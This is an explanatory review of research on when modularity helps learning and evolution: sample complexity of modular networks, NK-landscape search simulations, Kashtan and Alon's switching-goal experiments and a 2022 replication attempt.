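Interference can still matter with a good loss function, but whether modularity helps depends on the tasks and on whether connections are scarce. Bullinaria tested networks that took two numbers as input and had to classify each example in two different ways. For one pair of tasks, non-modular networks evolved when all connections were available, but for another pair, modular networks evolved however many connections were available. The fully connected networks also had more weights than the modular ones. When Bullinaria allowed fewer than half of the possible connections, modular networks evolved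 for every pair tested.

Network size may matter more when a search has no derivatives. Tosh's *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* describes an earlier comparison of networks whose weights evolved by mutation. With 25 nodes, a modular network did worse than one of two non-modular designs, but with 145 nodes it did better than both. This fits the idea that extra parameters hinder a search that uses only scores but may not hinder gradient descent, but the tasks were too different from Bullinaria's for a direct comparison. When Tosh allowed the connections to evolve gradually, even the large networks didn't become modular.

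### How many examples a network needs

The argument about data is based on the number of inputs a function combines, rather than the number of parameters in the network. Ten evenly spaced examples may be enough to record an arbitrary smooth function of one input. With two inputs, the same spacing takes 100 examples, and with nine it takes a billion. If the nine-input function is a sum of nine one-input functions, about 90 values could describe it.

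Boopathy and colleagues turned this intuition into a model of sample complexity, the number of training examples that a network needs to reach a given error on new ones. They treat a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which makes the error possible to calculate exactly. The target is a weighted sum of infinitely many random features, of which a network with *p* parameters can use only the first *p*. If the task has *m* input dimensions, the share of the target's variance that the network cannot represent is

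(p + 1)^(−1/Ωᵐ),

where Ω is a constant greater than 1. They chose this form so that the number of effective parameters in the target grows exponentially with *m*. When they fitted the model to the training errors of real networks, Ω came out at 1.57. A network with 1,000 parameters then misses 6% of the variance for two input dimensions and 89% for nine. Representing half the variance takes five parameters for two dimensions and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for nine, and in this model learning them takes a comparable number of examples. Boopathy and colleagues describe the growth in sample complexity as exponential, although the formula taken literally rises even faster.

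In their modular network, each module has an input bottleneck, meaning that it computes *b* numbers from the *m* inputs and uses only those. If *b* stays fixed as *m* grows, the module's function never has more than *b* input dimensions, and *b* replaces *m* in the formula. With *b* = 1 and 1,000 parameters, the missing share is 1.2%, whether the whole task has two input dimensions or 2,000.

The network must also learn which *b* directions each module should receive, which adds *mb* parameters. Boopathy and colleagues show that when the training set provides more target values than *p*, the predicted error on new examples doesn't depend on *m*. They conclude that the sample complexity is independent of the task's dimension. But their proof also assumes that *p* is greater than *mb*. If each example has *d* output values, the number of examples must therefore exceed *mb/d*. In this regime,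 it still has to grow in proportion to *m*, which is much slower than exponential growth.

Some of the assumptions favour the modular network. The target has the same structure as the network, a sum of modules that each depend on a few directions. More importantly, the output in the model is linear in those directions as well as in the other parameters, so finding the right division is a convex least-squares problem. In a real network, the directions sit inside nonlinear functions, so a search for them can get stuck.

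### When modular networks learn worse

Boopathy and colleagues tested their theory on targets made of sine waves. Each module of the target was a sum of waves along one direction in the input space, and the number of modules equalled the number of input dimensions, from two to nine. They measured how many examples different networks needed to reach the same error. A modular network with the right structure but random starting directions needed more examples than a monolithic one when trained in the ordinary way.

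A short calculation suggests why this task is so hard. The inputs are random with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a typical wave has a frequency of 2π. If a module looks along a direction at an angle α from the correct one, the part of the wave that it can predict has its height multiplied by

exp(−½(2π)² sin² α).

This is 55% at 10 degrees, 10% at 20 degrees and 0.005% at 45 degrees. In nine dimensions, even the best of 45 modules with random directions is typically more than 40 degrees from any given target direction, so it gets almost no signal about which way to turn. With slower waves, a module can start further from the target and still get a useful signal, so the task isn't hopeless, but a monolithic network can at least combine all nine inputs from the start.

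Boopathy and colleagues' learning rule lines up the modules with the task in a separate first stage of training. For a candidate direction, they calculate how large the weights would have to be to fit the training data. They expect wrong directions to need larger weights, so they adjust each direction to make these weights smaller. The network then trains in the usual way. On the sine task, this modular network needed fewer examples than either of the others, but the number still increased with the dimension.

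In a nonlinear variant, each module of the target depended on the distance from the input to a particular point. In a third task, Compositional CIFAR-10, the network received several small photographs joined into one input and had to assign each photograph to one of ten classes. The results below for six photographs use combinations of classes that didn't appear in training.

| Network | Loss on nonlinear sine task | Accuracy on six photographs |
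|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.302 | 42.6% |
| Modular, ordinary training | 0.555 | 45.3% |
| Modular, with the first stage | 0.393 | 49.9% |

With ordinary training, the modular network did better than the monolithic network on both tasks, so its poor result on the first sine task doesn't hold in general. The first stage clearly improved accuracy on the photographs. On the nonlinear sine task, its advantage over ordinary modular training was about as large as the statistical uncertainty from five runs, so it is only weak evidence that the first stage helps there.

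In the photograph task, all 32 modules shared the same weights, because each had the same job, recognising one photograph. Each module could therefore learn from all six photographs in every example, much as DeepProbLog's shared digit reader could learn from both images. Some of the improvement may come from sharing weights rather than from dividing the input.

### Finding the division

In further tests on the original sine task, Boopathy and colleagues gave some networks the target's true directions and kept them fixed. When the task had many dimensions, these networks did only slightly better than networks that used the first stage, and when it had few, they did slightly worse. Keeping the directions from the first stage fixed made the results much worse, so the first stage found useful starting points rather than exact solutions.

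The method still needs a good deal of information from its designers. They decided that the output should be a sum of modules and tailored the measure of weight size to each task, though they didn't have to specify which directions the network should use.

Similar difficulties occur in tasks other than sine waves. Boopathy and colleagues cite *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) as finding that networks often fail to make the best use of their modules, even when those modules could improve performance. Studies of routing networks, which learn which module should process each input, found that training can be unstable. It can also suffer from module collapse, in which the network sends most inputs to a few modules and hardly uses the rest. Gradient descent may therefore not give separate jobs to the modules a designer provides.

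Altenberg's point about alignment therefore applies to neural networks too. The theoretical saving in data applies only to networks that already have the right division into modules or can find it easily.

Researchers usually work out how to divide a task themselves. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, distinguish between splitting a task into similar subtasks and splitting it into dissimilar ones. Similar subtasks can be easy to identify, as when a designer trains one classifier for each class of object. Identifying dissimilar ones usually requires expert knowledge, and the paper lists automatic decomposition as a problem for future research. In one of its examples, designers used their knowledge of the Amharic script to build a system that recognises each character's consonant and vowel separately.

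## Incomplete factorisation and wrong divisions

The two images in the digit adder are unrelated, so reading them factorises exactly. Suppose the same person had written both digits. The handwriting in the left image might then help to tell whether the right image is a 1 or a 7. Two separate readers would still do well, but a network that looked at both images could do slightly better. Most real computations probably factorise incompletely in this way, and people who divide them into parts often don't know which parts are related.

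### Strong blocks and weak links

An interaction matrix records how strongly the elements of a system affect one another. The elements could be genes, weights or parts of a machine. In this invented example, each number is the strength with which the element at the top of the column affects the element at the start of the row:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | – | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
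| a₂ | 0.8 | – | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.7 | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| b₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | – | 0.7 |
| b₃ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | – |

The elements fall into two blocks of three, with strong interactions inside each block and a few weak links between them. Simon called this near decomposability. If every number outside the blocks were zero, the system would be fully decomposable.

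Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, used the idea to explain why all multicelled organisms seem to consist of components within components. He argued that under the usual conditions of mutation, crossover and selection, nearly decomposable systems gain fitness much faster than other systems and therefore reproduce faster. Like the parable of the watchmakers, this argument doesn't explain how the first such organisms arose.

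Simulations presented at ISHPSSB (2001), a conference on the history and philosophy of biology, had already cast doubt on Simon's older version of the argument. In them, selection linked even apparently unrelated elements across the whole organism. Hitchhiking on the Royal Road is a similar case.

### A link that separate searches miss

Most models of incomplete factorisation use NK landscapes, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced. A system has *N* elements, each on or off, and each element's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* others. For every combination of those states, the modeller draws the contribution at random between 0 and 1. The system's fitness is the average of the contributions.

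When *K* = 0, each element's best state doesn't depend on the others, so a search that changes one element at a time always reaches the best setting. When *K* = *N* − 1, changing any element redraws every contribution. A setting is a local peak if it scores higher than all *N* settings that differ from it by one element, which happens with probability 1/(*N* + 1). A system of 12 elements has 4,096 settings and about 315 peaks. On such a landscape, which researchers call rugged, the same search usually stops at a peak that isn't the highest.

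In *Optimal modularity*, Frenken and Mendritzki (2011) give an example with three elements and two functions. The first function depends on elements 1 and 2, and the second on elements 2 and 3. Elements 1 and 2 can therefore form one block and element 3 another, with a single link from element 2 to the second function.

| Elements 1, 2, 3 | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
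| 000 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 001 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 011 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Suppose one search sets elements 1 and 2 to maximise the first function, while another sets element 3 to maximise the second. The first search settles on 11, which gives 0.9, over 00, which gives 0.8. With element 2 on, the second function can't exceed 0.3. The system ends at 110, with an average of 0.60. At 000, the first function would be 0.1 lower but the second would be 0.6 higher, for an average of 0.85.

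A search guided by the average can also stop at 110 if it changes one element at a time, because all three single changes lower the average. If it can change elements 1 and 2 together, it will find 000. So the outcome depends on which score the search uses to decide whether to keep a change, and on how many elements it can change at once.

Links in an NK landscape can be few but not weak, because changing an element draws a new random value for every fitness contribution that depends on it. Results from these models therefore apply more directly to systems with a few strong links than to those with many weak ones.

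### The best number of modules

Frenken and Mendritzki distinguish decomposable systems, whose parts don't interact, from modular systems, whose parts interact only through an interface. The interface consists of elements that have no function of their own but affect how the parts work, as the shape of a socket affects the design of a plug. Once the interface is fixed, a search can optimise each module separately, but it must repeat this for every possible interface to be sure of finding the best system.

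They calculated how many modules would minimise the time needed to find the best setting of the whole system with certainty. Their model has one interface element per module, all modules are the same size, and the search tests every module in parallel, one setting per period. If *N* on–off elements form *M* modules, finding the best modules takes 2^(N/M) periods for each of the 2^M interfaces. The total is

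2^(N/M + M),

which is smallest when *M* is the square root of *N*. For nine elements, the times are:

| Design | Interface elements | Periods |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 0 | 512 |
| Three isolated modules | 0 | 8 |
| Three modules with an interface | 3 | 64 |
| Nine modules with an interface | 9 | 1,024 |

Searching each module takes too long when there are too few modules, and searching the interface takes too long when there are too many. In this version of the model, the two mistakes slow the search equally. The best division of 64 elements is into eight modules, which takes 65,536 periods, while four or sixteen modules would take 16 times as long.

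Modules can contain smaller modules with interfaces of their own. Frenken and Mendritzki found that the best number of layers for this nesting is the natural logarithm of *N*, with about three elements in each of the smallest modules. A system of 27 elements in three layers takes 512 periods, compared with 134 million for an undivided one.

They concluded that having too many layers is safer than having too few, because the search time falls steeply as the first layers are added and then rises slowly. However, their graph shows the logarithm of the time, so even the slow rise represents a large increase. For 100 elements, twenty layers take about 6,300 times as long as the best number, about five. With no division, the search takes much longer still, at 2¹⁰⁰ periods.

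The model assumes that designing the interface takes no time. It also compares different systems, because adding an interface redraws all the fitness values. The modular system's best setting may be worse than the original's, although Frenken and Mendritzki expect the difference to become negligible in large systems. Their result supports the claim that modular systems are quicker to search once somebody has found an interface that captures every interaction between the modules.

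### Quick searches that get stuck

*The Value and Costs of Modularity* (Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues, 2004) kept the problem fixed and changed only how the search divided it. The landscape had ten random blocks of five elements, with no links between blocks. (The paper gives the total as 40 elements, but ten blocks of five make 50.) Three populations of 100 agents searched it for 10,000 steps. At each step, an agent picked one module, changed some of its elements at random and kept the change if the total score improved. The modules had one element in the first population, five in the second and ten in the third.

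Every agent with modules of five found the best setting, and no agent in the other two populations did. The agents with one-element modules were far ahead early on but then got stuck. A random block of five has about five peaks for a search that changes one element at a time. If the search reached the best peak in one block out of three, only one agent in 59,000 would get all ten blocks right. The agents with modules of ten couldn't get stuck, but they were slow. Their chance of perfecting a given block could be as low as 1 in 12,600 per step, compared with 1 in 500 for agents with modules of five.

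Brusoni and colleagues then added selection. Every 50 steps, they removed the 20 agents with the lowest scores and replaced them with new agents that used the search strategies of the best agents. The one-element strategy took over, although it could rarely if ever find the best setting. But the new agents started from random settings, so this replacement rule favoured strategies that improve quickly from a poor start.

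A finer division can also be enough when the search needs only a good solution, not the best one. Brusoni and colleagues generated random landscapes with *N* = 12 and *K* = 5 on which only an undivided search was guaranteed to reach the best setting. When they accepted any setting in the top few per cent, much smaller modules were enough.

They also claim that searches with larger modules do better when the environment is volatile, even if the problem factorises completely. In one test, they moved every agent to a random setting at each step, so no agent could build on earlier progress. A search that could change many elements at once made larger gains from poor settings than one that changed a single element. In another test, a shock altered half of the landscape every 20 steps, but the results cover only the first step after each shock. These results show that large changes help a search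 recover from a sudden loss, but not that a search that makes them does better over the whole period between shocks.

### Too fine or too coarse

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated designers who must guess the right division. Their landscape had 30 elements in five blocks with a few links between them, and they divided the search into anything from one module to 30. In every period, each module tested a change to one of its elements and kept it if the module's own score rose, whatever happened to the others. A random setting scores about 0.5, and after 100 periods the average scores were:

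| Modules in the search | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (correct) | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Searches with three or six modules did about as well as searches with the correct division, but those with ten or more did significantly worse. With 30 modules, the score kept going up and down without improving much. This can happen, for example, when two elements contribute to fitness only if they are in the same state, and each is its own module. If one is on and the other off, changing either would help, so both change and they still differ. Ethiraj and Levinthal found a similar but slower pattern when only one module changed per period, so simultaneous changes cannot be the whole explanation.

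The problem has been compared to Intel's development of the Itanium chip, in which separate teams designed different modules. Small changes to speed up slow signals often disrupted other parts of the chip, and other teams had to rework their designs.

Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that designers should prefer too few modules to too many, but this does not hold in every case. In a further simulation that also let firms copy modules from one another, each excess module lowered the score by 0.0075 and each missing module lowered it by 0.0059. The penalties per module are similar, but a designer can have up to 25 modules too many and at most four too few. When firms copied modules without making changes of their own, having too many modules lowered the score less than having too few.

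Frenken and Mendritzki explain that their own model focuses on the benefits of modularity, while Ethiraj and Levinthal's focuses on the costs. Frenken and Mendritzki thought neither model could show how finely to divide a system in general. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite a study by Fleming and Sorenson, who found that inventions with an intermediate degree of modularity tend to be the most useful.

The simulations also differ in what goes wrong. In Brusoni and colleagues' model, searches with modules that are too small get stuck. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's, those searches never settle, and searches with modules that are too large get stuck. The search rules explain the difference. Brusoni and colleagues' agents kept only changes that improved the whole system, so the total score could never fall. They could also change several elements of a module at once, which allowed agents with large modules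 to escape from local peaks. Ethiraj and Levinthal's modules changed one element at a time, whatever their size.

Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, reproduced both kinds of search. They found that much of the advantage of Brusoni and colleagues' search over Ethiraj and Levinthal's came from changing several elements at once. Brusoni and colleagues' search also did better on problems that don't divide into modules, although by a smaller margin.

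### Exchanging parts

Many organisms inherit genes from their parents and also acquire pieces of genetic material from other organisms, a process called horizontal gene transfer. *Modularity Enhances the Rate of Evolution in a Rugged Fitness Landscape* (2015) analyses a population that evolves by mutation and such transfers, and applies the analysis to the influenza virus. On rugged fitness landscapes, the population evolved to a higher fitness if the landscape was modular. The effect of modularity was proportional to the rate of transfer, so it disappeared without transfer.

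This is probably because a transferred piece brings its internal interactions with it. On a modular landscape, a piece that was good in one organism will probably be good in another, while on a non-modular one it has much the same effect as many random mutations at once. The comparison is between landscapes, not between modular and monolithic organisms on the same problem, so it is evidence that populations that can exchange parts adapt better to problems that factorise.

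Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations suggest that such exchanges help most when firms know how well each module performs. Firms that copied the better modules raised their scores steeply at first, then more slowly through small changes within modules. Together, the two processes reached 0.718 with the correct division, compared with 0.680 for small changes alone. But when ten firms knew only each firm's aggregate score, copying modules from the successful ones brought little benefit.

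Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, note that restricting a search to modular solutions makes it faster, because there are exponentially fewer settings to consider, but often excludes the best solution. They also suggest why the calculations by Orr and by Welch and Waxman showed so little benefit from modularity. Fisher's model has a smooth landscape, whereas the benefits of modularity may appear only on rugged ones.

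### Modules that depend on each other

Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, question whether modules must be nearly independent. Modules with few connections between them can still affect one another strongly. In a system with modular interdependency, each module has a few good states, but which is best depends on the states of other modules.

Suppose eight switches form two blocks of four. Each block earns four points if all its switches agree and nothing otherwise. A link between the blocks earns three more points if the fourth and fifth switches agree. The best settings are all on and all off, with 11 points each. If the first block is all on and the second all off, the score is eight. Each block then earns its full four points, and changing any single switch lowers the total.

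Dividing the problem still saves a lot of work. Searching the blocks separately takes 16 trials each and leaves two good states per block. The search then has only four combinations to compare, so the total is 36 trials instead of 256. For eight blocks of eight switches, linked in a chain in the same way, the total is 2,048 + 256 = 2,304 trials, an eighth more than if the blocks were independent. But the search must keep both good states of every block, because if it keeps only the first one it finds, it may be unable to correct a mismatch later.

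A population can keep both states in different individuals and combine them by exchanging parts. Watson (2002) identified systems with modular interdependency while studying whether evolution can combine parts to produce things that it could not produce by accumulating small changes.

### When to search the parts separately

The loss from ignoring a link depends on how strong it is. Let x and y be the settings of two blocks, and suppose that the total score is

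A(x) + B(y) + L(x, y),

where the link term L always lies between −δ and δ. Choosing x to maximise A and y to maximise B then gives a score at most 2δ below the best possible one. In Frenken and Mendritzki's three-element example, the link moves the average by at most 0.15 in either direction, so the loss could not exceed 0.30, and it was in fact 0.25. As in gradient descent, many weak links can add up. Two blocks of 100 elements have 10,000 possible links between them, so each has to be very weak for the bound to guarantee a small loss.

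Separate search is most useful when time is short. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, the undivided search was behind after 100 periods but reached 0.685 after 1,000, slightly above where search with the correct division levelled off, at 0.680. The undivided search was behind early on partly because it tested one change per period, while the five modules together tested five. A search can also work on the blocks separately first and then allow changes that span several blocks. This keeps the early speed, and it can repair mismatches if the later changes are large enough.

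If the designers are unsure of the division, it is safest to judge changes by the score of the whole system. Fang and Kim recommend this, along with changing several elements of one module at a time. When the division is known to be right, they recommend judging each change by the module's own score. Module scores give the search the information about individual parts that the fourth premise of the 2022 hypothesis requires, but they are misleading if the division separates elements that interact strongly.

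## Goals that change one part at a time

Under a fixed goal, being easy to search may help a modular design reach a solution first, but after that it has no advantage over a tangled design that does the same job. If the goal keeps changing, the search has to resume after every change, and designs that readapt slowly fall behind each time. Ease of search could then become a lasting selective advantage, as the fifth premise of the 2022 hypothesis requires.

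Researchers call goals modularly varying if they share sub-computations and differ only in one part or in how the parts combine. For example, a network that reads two digits might have to output their sum for a while, then their difference, then the sum again. It can keep the parts that read the digits and change only the arithmetic step.

### A tenth of the parameters

The 2022 project's explanation is that modularity reduces the number of dimensions to search. When the goal changes, almost all the parameters of a typical tangled network may have to change, because it is hard to alter one thing without altering everything else. In a perfectly modular network, only one module has to change. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions.

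How much this speeds up the search depends on the method. With 60 on–off switches, a blind search through a module of six takes at most 64 trials, while one through the whole network takes up to 10¹⁸. A search guided only by scores takes time proportional to the number of parameters, so it would be ten times faster on the module. The members were unsure about gradient descent near a solution, but guessed that the condition number grows somewhere between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself, so the search would need three to ten times fewer steps. All these figures assume that the search changes only the right module, whereas random mutations fall on every module.

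The members called a change from one goal to another modular if two networks exist that solve one goal each and differ only in the parameters of a single module. A participant objected that this definition is too broad. A network can often do its whole task with a tenth of its parameters, so any two goals would meet the definition if the module that changes held that tenth and the rest of the network did nothing. One of the members accepted the objection. To meet it, the definition would have to require that the unchanged part does useful work for both goals.

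Even with a better definition, a tangled network with no modules might adapt as easily as a modular one. Suppose the goal alternates between "and" and "or". The tangled network could compute both answers and use a single weight to choose between them. It would then have to change only that weight each time the goal changed.

### Logic circuits and a small retina

The best-known experiments are by Kashtan and Alon, who published *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* in 2005. In one of them they evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. The goal was

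(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z),

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. In some runs the goal stayed the same, and in others it switched every 20 generations between this formula and one with OR in place of AND.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, show a typical circuit from each kind of run. The fixed-goal circuit has 10 gates and no modules, while the switching-goal circuit has 11 gates in three modules. Two of the modules compute XOR, and the third computes AND or OR, depending on the current goal.

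A modular circuit for the fixed goal needs 10 NAND gates, four for each XOR and two for the AND. The non-modular circuit that evolved uses the same number, so saving gates doesn't explain why the search found it. Kashtan and colleagues explain that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually score higher. Even when a simulation starts from a modular solution, the modularity soon disappears, because so many mutations connect one module to another that at least one of them nearly always raises fitness.

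The other experiment used small neural networks and an artificial retina of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns in the left half count as a left object, and certain patterns in the right half count as a right object. The network must report whether both objects are present (the "and" goal) or whether at least one is (the "or" goal). If half of the 16 possible patterns on each side count as objects, the two goals require different answers for 128 of the 256 images. A modular network can still switch between them by changing one threshold. If its left and right detectors each output 0 or 1, a final unit that adds the two outputs gives the "and" answer with a threshold of 1.5 and the "or" answer with a threshold of 0.5.

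Kashtan and Alon reported that networks evolved for the fixed "and" goal were non-modular. When the goal alternated, the networks developed one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined them, and only the final part changed at each switch. They suggested that repeated switching guides the population to a region of modular networks where good solutions for both goals lie close together. If the result is reliable, it supports the strongest of the three claims, since nobody supplied the division into parts or a separate score for each part.

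### Faster evolution towards a moving goal

In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found that changing the goal could speed up evolution in simulations. They counted the generations that a random initial population needed to reach a perfect solution, with the goal either fixed or changing. The speed-up was largest when goals kept some of their subproblems from one change to the next. For the hardest logic-circuit goals, they measured a speed-up by a factor of 95 ± 45.

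The speed-up was larger for harder goals. In the logic circuits, it grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the time needed to reach the goal when it is fixed. The time needed under changing goals therefore grew roughly as T^0.3. If one goal takes a thousand times longer to reach than another when both are fixed, it takes only about eight times longer when both vary.

Kashtan and colleagues suggest that changing goals push populations away from local peaks and guide them towards modular solutions that adapt easily. The Weizmann Institute's press release on the work, *Switching Goals*, gives the analogy of an animal that must always eat, avoid being eaten and reproduce, but in environments that combine these needs differently.

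This experiment compared two ways of setting goals, not modular with monolithic networks, so some of the speed-up could come from escaping local peaks, which might help a population whatever its structure. Changing environments also don't consistently help. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) compared changing and static environments in 105 experimental set-ups and found mixed effects on the highest fitness that populations reached. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which measured the time to a perfect solution.

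### A model with an exact solution

The 2009 paper replaces the circuits with a model simple enough to solve by hand. The evolving system is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. The squared error of the outputs lowers its fitness, as does a small penalty equal to ε times the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the matrix.

With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the first output is ax₁ + bx₂. In the modular solution, a = 1 and b = 0, so the first output depends only on the first input. Suppose the goal is that the inputs (1, 1) give the outputs (1, 1). For the first output, this requires only that a + b = 1, which many pairs satisfy. Selection also favours a small a² + b², which is ½ when a = b = ½ and 1 in the modular solution. Evolution under this fixed goal therefore ends at a = b = ½, which is not modular.

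Another goal is that the inputs (1, −1) give the outputs (1, −1), which requires a − b = 1. Its cheapest solution is also non-modular, with a = ½ and b = −½. But only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both goals. When the two goals alternate quickly, what matters is the average of their squared errors, which is

½(a + b − 1)² + ½(a − b − 1)² = (a − 1)² + b².

The fitness function has a long, nearly level ridge for a single goal and a round peak at the modular solution for the average. In the model, *a* and *b* climb this function at a speed proportional to its slope. The table gives the results for ε = 0.01.

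| Goal | a and b settle near | Slowest rate of approach | Time to get 1,000 times closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.02 | 345 |
| a − b = 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.02 | 345 |
| Alternating quickly | 1 and 0 | 2.02 | 3.4 |

The search settles about a hundred times faster when the goals alternate, and the difference grows as ε shrinks. Even if the second goal applies only a tenth of the time, *a* and *b* still settle at about 0.97 and 0.02.

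This speed-up is less impressive than it looks, because under the fixed goal a + b = 1 the output is almost exactly right within two time units. During the remaining 343, the search only shifts strength from one connection to the other to reduce the cost. In the 2007 simulations, by contrast, populations under changing goals solved the task itself sooner. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no local peaks, and expect such peaks would increase the advantage of changing goals.

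The model also produces modularity when quick readaptation gives no advantage. Each goal gives one equation for *a* and *b*, and the two equations together have only one solution. That solution is modular because the goals were chosen to share a modular solution. If two goals share a non-modular solution, the search finds it just as quickly. Random goals for larger systems usually have no solution in common, and switching between them leads to a poor compromise.

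With three inputs, the lowest penalty for solving one of the paper's fixed goals is 3.7ε, while the modular solution has a penalty of 5ε. When goals stop changing, the system moves towards the solution with the lower penalty, and modularity disappears over a time of about 1/ε.

In another version, which comes closer to selection for adaptability, the two goals have slightly different modular solutions, a distance η apart, and the system moves from one to the other whenever the goal switches. This works if each goal lasts long enough for the system to cover that distance, but not long enough for it to drift towards a non-modular solution. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each goal has to last roughly 0.1 to 100 time units. Kashtan and colleagues say that evolution selects the modular structure here for its ability to adapt quickly, although the version solved by hand has only a single system following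 the slope, with no competitors to select between. They report similar results with genetic algorithms, in which systems do compete.

### The failed replication of 2022

The 2022 project tried to repeat the retina experiment, but its networks were non-modular with both fixed and switching goals. Its members left out the logic circuits because the neural networks were easier to program. They also used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon did for choosing which networks reproduce. They got the same result when they tried other selection rules, mutation rates and population sizes.

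The project's members said that the replication had only "mostly" failed, because they had not yet tested the circuits or followed the original procedure exactly. They argued that if switching goals explains modularity throughout biology, it shouldn't depend on small details of the set-up. That argument is reasonable, but a failure under altered conditions doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Some of the details may matter a good deal. For instance, in at least one of Kashtan and Alon's searches, separate populations exchanged copies of their 50 best networks every ten generations. In June 2022 the project asked others to repeat the logic-circuit experiment, and reported that Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it.

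One of the members' two possible explanations for their result was over-fitting. Networks that face the same switch repeatedly may evolve to handle that particular switch, like the tangled network that computes both answers and chooses between them with one weight. Such a network may handle the only change that ever happens even better than a modular network, which can cope with many possible changes. The members thought of this after reading *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), in which Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved modular networks by penalising connections and found that these adapted more easily than others.

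The other explanation was that the search could not find modular solutions at all. Giving the evolved networks a new goal, such as reporting a left object only when there is no right object, could help distinguish the two explanations. Over-fitted networks should adapt quickly to the familiar switch between goals but slowly to the new goal. If the networks adapt slowly to both, over-fitting is not the explanation.

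### Goals that never repeat

The project proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set to prevent over-fitting. All the goals would share the same subtasks, and no goal would be repeated. For two digits *x* and *y*, the network might have to output *ax* + *by*, with new values of *a* and *b* every few passes through the data. It would not receive *a* and *b* as inputs, so it could learn them only through the loss. The members recognised that training might fail to keep up with the changes.

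Someone replied with a small informal test of this idea. The networks were given two MNIST digits side by side, and their second-to-last layer had only two units. One group trained on the ordinary sum for 100 passes through the data. For the other group, *a* and *b* were random non-zero integers from −8 to 8 that changed every ten passes. The last ten passes for this group used the ordinary sum.

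To measure modularity, the tester replaced one digit, kept the other the same, and recorded how much the network's activity changed relative to its overall size. In a network with separate readers, much of the activity should stay the same, though the tester was not satisfied with this measure. The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, about a fifth lower. Each kind of training had only about four runs, and training with varying goals failed completely once or twice.

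That dissatisfaction is justified, because the measure can't detect separate modules. It depends only on the lengths of the activity vectors and the distances between them, and rotating the coordinates changes neither. A layer whose units each mix information about both digits can therefore have the same value as a layer whose units each respond to only one digit. The lower value shows that varying goals changed something, but not that they separated the readers.

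The varying goals don't require separate readers either. The two units in the second-to-last layer could represent *x* and *y*, but they could equally well represent x + y and x − y, since

ax + by = ½(a + b)(x + y) + ½(a − b)(x − y).

Either network can meet any new goal by changing its two output weights. But if only *b* changes, the network with separate digits has to change just one weight, while the mixed network has to change both. Goals that change one coefficient at a time would therefore favour the modular network slightly more than goals that change every coefficient at once.

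In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved logic circuits and models of folded RNA molecules under goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. These systems adapted quickly to new combinations of the subgoals. This is evidence against over-fitting, because a system tuned to one familiar switch between goals should not be able to do that. The experiments did not use the retina task, so over-fitting remains possible there.

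### Several activity patterns at once

Another participant in the 2022 discussion doubted whether evolution would deal with a recurring change by mutation at all. If a soil microbe lives for a week, some generations live in winter and others in summer. The participant expected such a species to evolve a season sensor that switches its behaviour, rather than evolve its winter behaviour again every year. The retina networks could not evolve such a switch, because their eight inputs carried no information about the current goal.

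Modularity can also evolve in a single network that behaves in several ways. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Espinosa-Soto and Wagner simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off until their activity settles into a stable pattern. Selection favoured networks that could produce two patterns, depending on the starting state. Modularity increased when some genes had the same activity in both patterns and others did not.

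For example, suppose an active gene has the value +1 and an inactive one −1, and a gene is active when its total input is positive. Gene A should be active in both patterns. It receives an input of 1 from a gene that is always active, and an input of *w* times the value of gene B, which is active only in the first pattern. A's total input is therefore 1 + *w* in the first pattern and 1 − *w* in the second. If *w* is 0.5, A is active in both patterns, but if *w* is 1.5, A is inactive in the second. A strong link from B does no harm when only the first pattern matters, but selection for both patterns removes it. Weak links can remain, so the result is near decomposability rather than complete separation.

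Selection here doesn't depend on how fast a network readapts, because a network with a harmful link fails immediately in one of the patterns. This makes modularity easier to explain than in the retina experiment, but it also means the result is not evidence that ease of search produces modularity.

*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) describes similar simulations, in which selection favoured one pattern for 2,000 generations and then both patterns for another 8,000. The modularity score rose from −0.16 to 2.46 after selection for the second pattern began. (This score uses a different scale from Q, which cannot exceed 1.) Modularity increased more when the networks had few connections. It also increased more when random disturbances altered the starting states, probably because the disturbances exposed harmful links that would otherwise have had no effect.

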